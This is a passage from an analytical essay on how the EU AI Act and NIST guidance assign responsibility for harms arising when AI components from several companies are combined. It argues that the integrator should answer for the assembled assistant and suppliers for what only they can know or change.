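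The rules on modifying models leave another gap. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. D's training of B's model would use a tiny fraction of that threshold, so D wouldn't become the provider. B's documentation describes the model before D changed it, and the rules for models don't require anyone to document the changed version. If D's training has weakened the model's refusals, only the rules for systems can require D to find out.

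The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added fines for breaches of Article 25's duties to cooperate and make written agreements. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under its new dates, the high-risk rules, including Article 25, will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

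Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Replacing a component could therefore make the full set of duties apply. When CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) appeared in June, the AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. Splitting a system into parts probably won't avoid the rules. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* describes draft guidelines that extend the high-risk label to connected AI systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

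### Whether anyone has to test the whole

Article 9, not Article 25, requires providers of high-risk systems to test the assembled system before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds they have set in advance. Because the duty applies to the whole system, separate results for its components wouldn't be enough. But providers largely choose the tests themselves, so they could comply without looking for combination harm.

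Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned certain systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and this ban applies to ordinary products. It covers systems built for the purpose. It also covers any system from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material, if its provider hasn't put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. If D lets users edit photos of people, it has to meet this standard whichever company made the generator.

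The European Parliament and Council list cleaned training data, refusal training, prompt checks and output filters as possible safeguards. In D's pipeline, different companies are responsible for these measures. The measures are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such material. The law doesn't prescribe an end-to-end test, but D could hardly demonstrate that reduction or prevention without one.

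*AI 600-1*, the 2024 guidance on generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "value chain and component integration" among twelve risks. It advises organisations to vet suppliers, plan for failures in supplied components, and reassess another company's model before using it for something its original tests didn't cover. That advice supports testing the assembled system, but the guidance is voluntary.

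### Who should carry the duty

There are good reasons to make the integrator, D, responsible. D chose the components, joined them and decided what the assistant may do, and only D has the whole request. A can't test for harm from a combination it has never heard of. Making D responsible also gives an injured user one company to complain to. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot. An integrator that expects to pay for failures has a reason to choose suppliers that provide good evidence.

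But D can't fix every fault it is responsible for. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a company may be unable to reverse a change made earlier in the chain, whatever it does to its own component. D can block bad pictures from C's generator but can't retrain it, whereas C could correct the fault once for all its customers. A small integrator may also be unable to make a large supplier share test results. Schnurr, in *Rules for high risk AI systems under the AI Act*, argues that clearer rules on modifications and information sharing would help assign responsibility to the companies best placed to manage each risk.

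Putting the whole duty on integrators would also encourage suppliers to disclaim as much as they can. OpenAI did so openly with CLIP, and Article 25 lets the original provider of a system avoid its duty to cooperate by ruling out high-risk uses in advance. Such statements protect suppliers without making their components safer in other companies' products.

Companies can share the work while one of them holds final responsibility. If each company answers only for its own component, nobody answers for the sketch that puts a lily beside a cat, because no supplier has broken a promise. D should therefore answer for the assembled assistant, including the connections between components, and each supplier should answer for what only it can know or change. For C, that means known failures, notice of new versions, and the monitors inside its generator.

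If C won't agree to this, D can still test the generator from outside, check every picture and keep a second supplier ready. D should also leave out features it can't make safe without C's help, such as editing photos of people.
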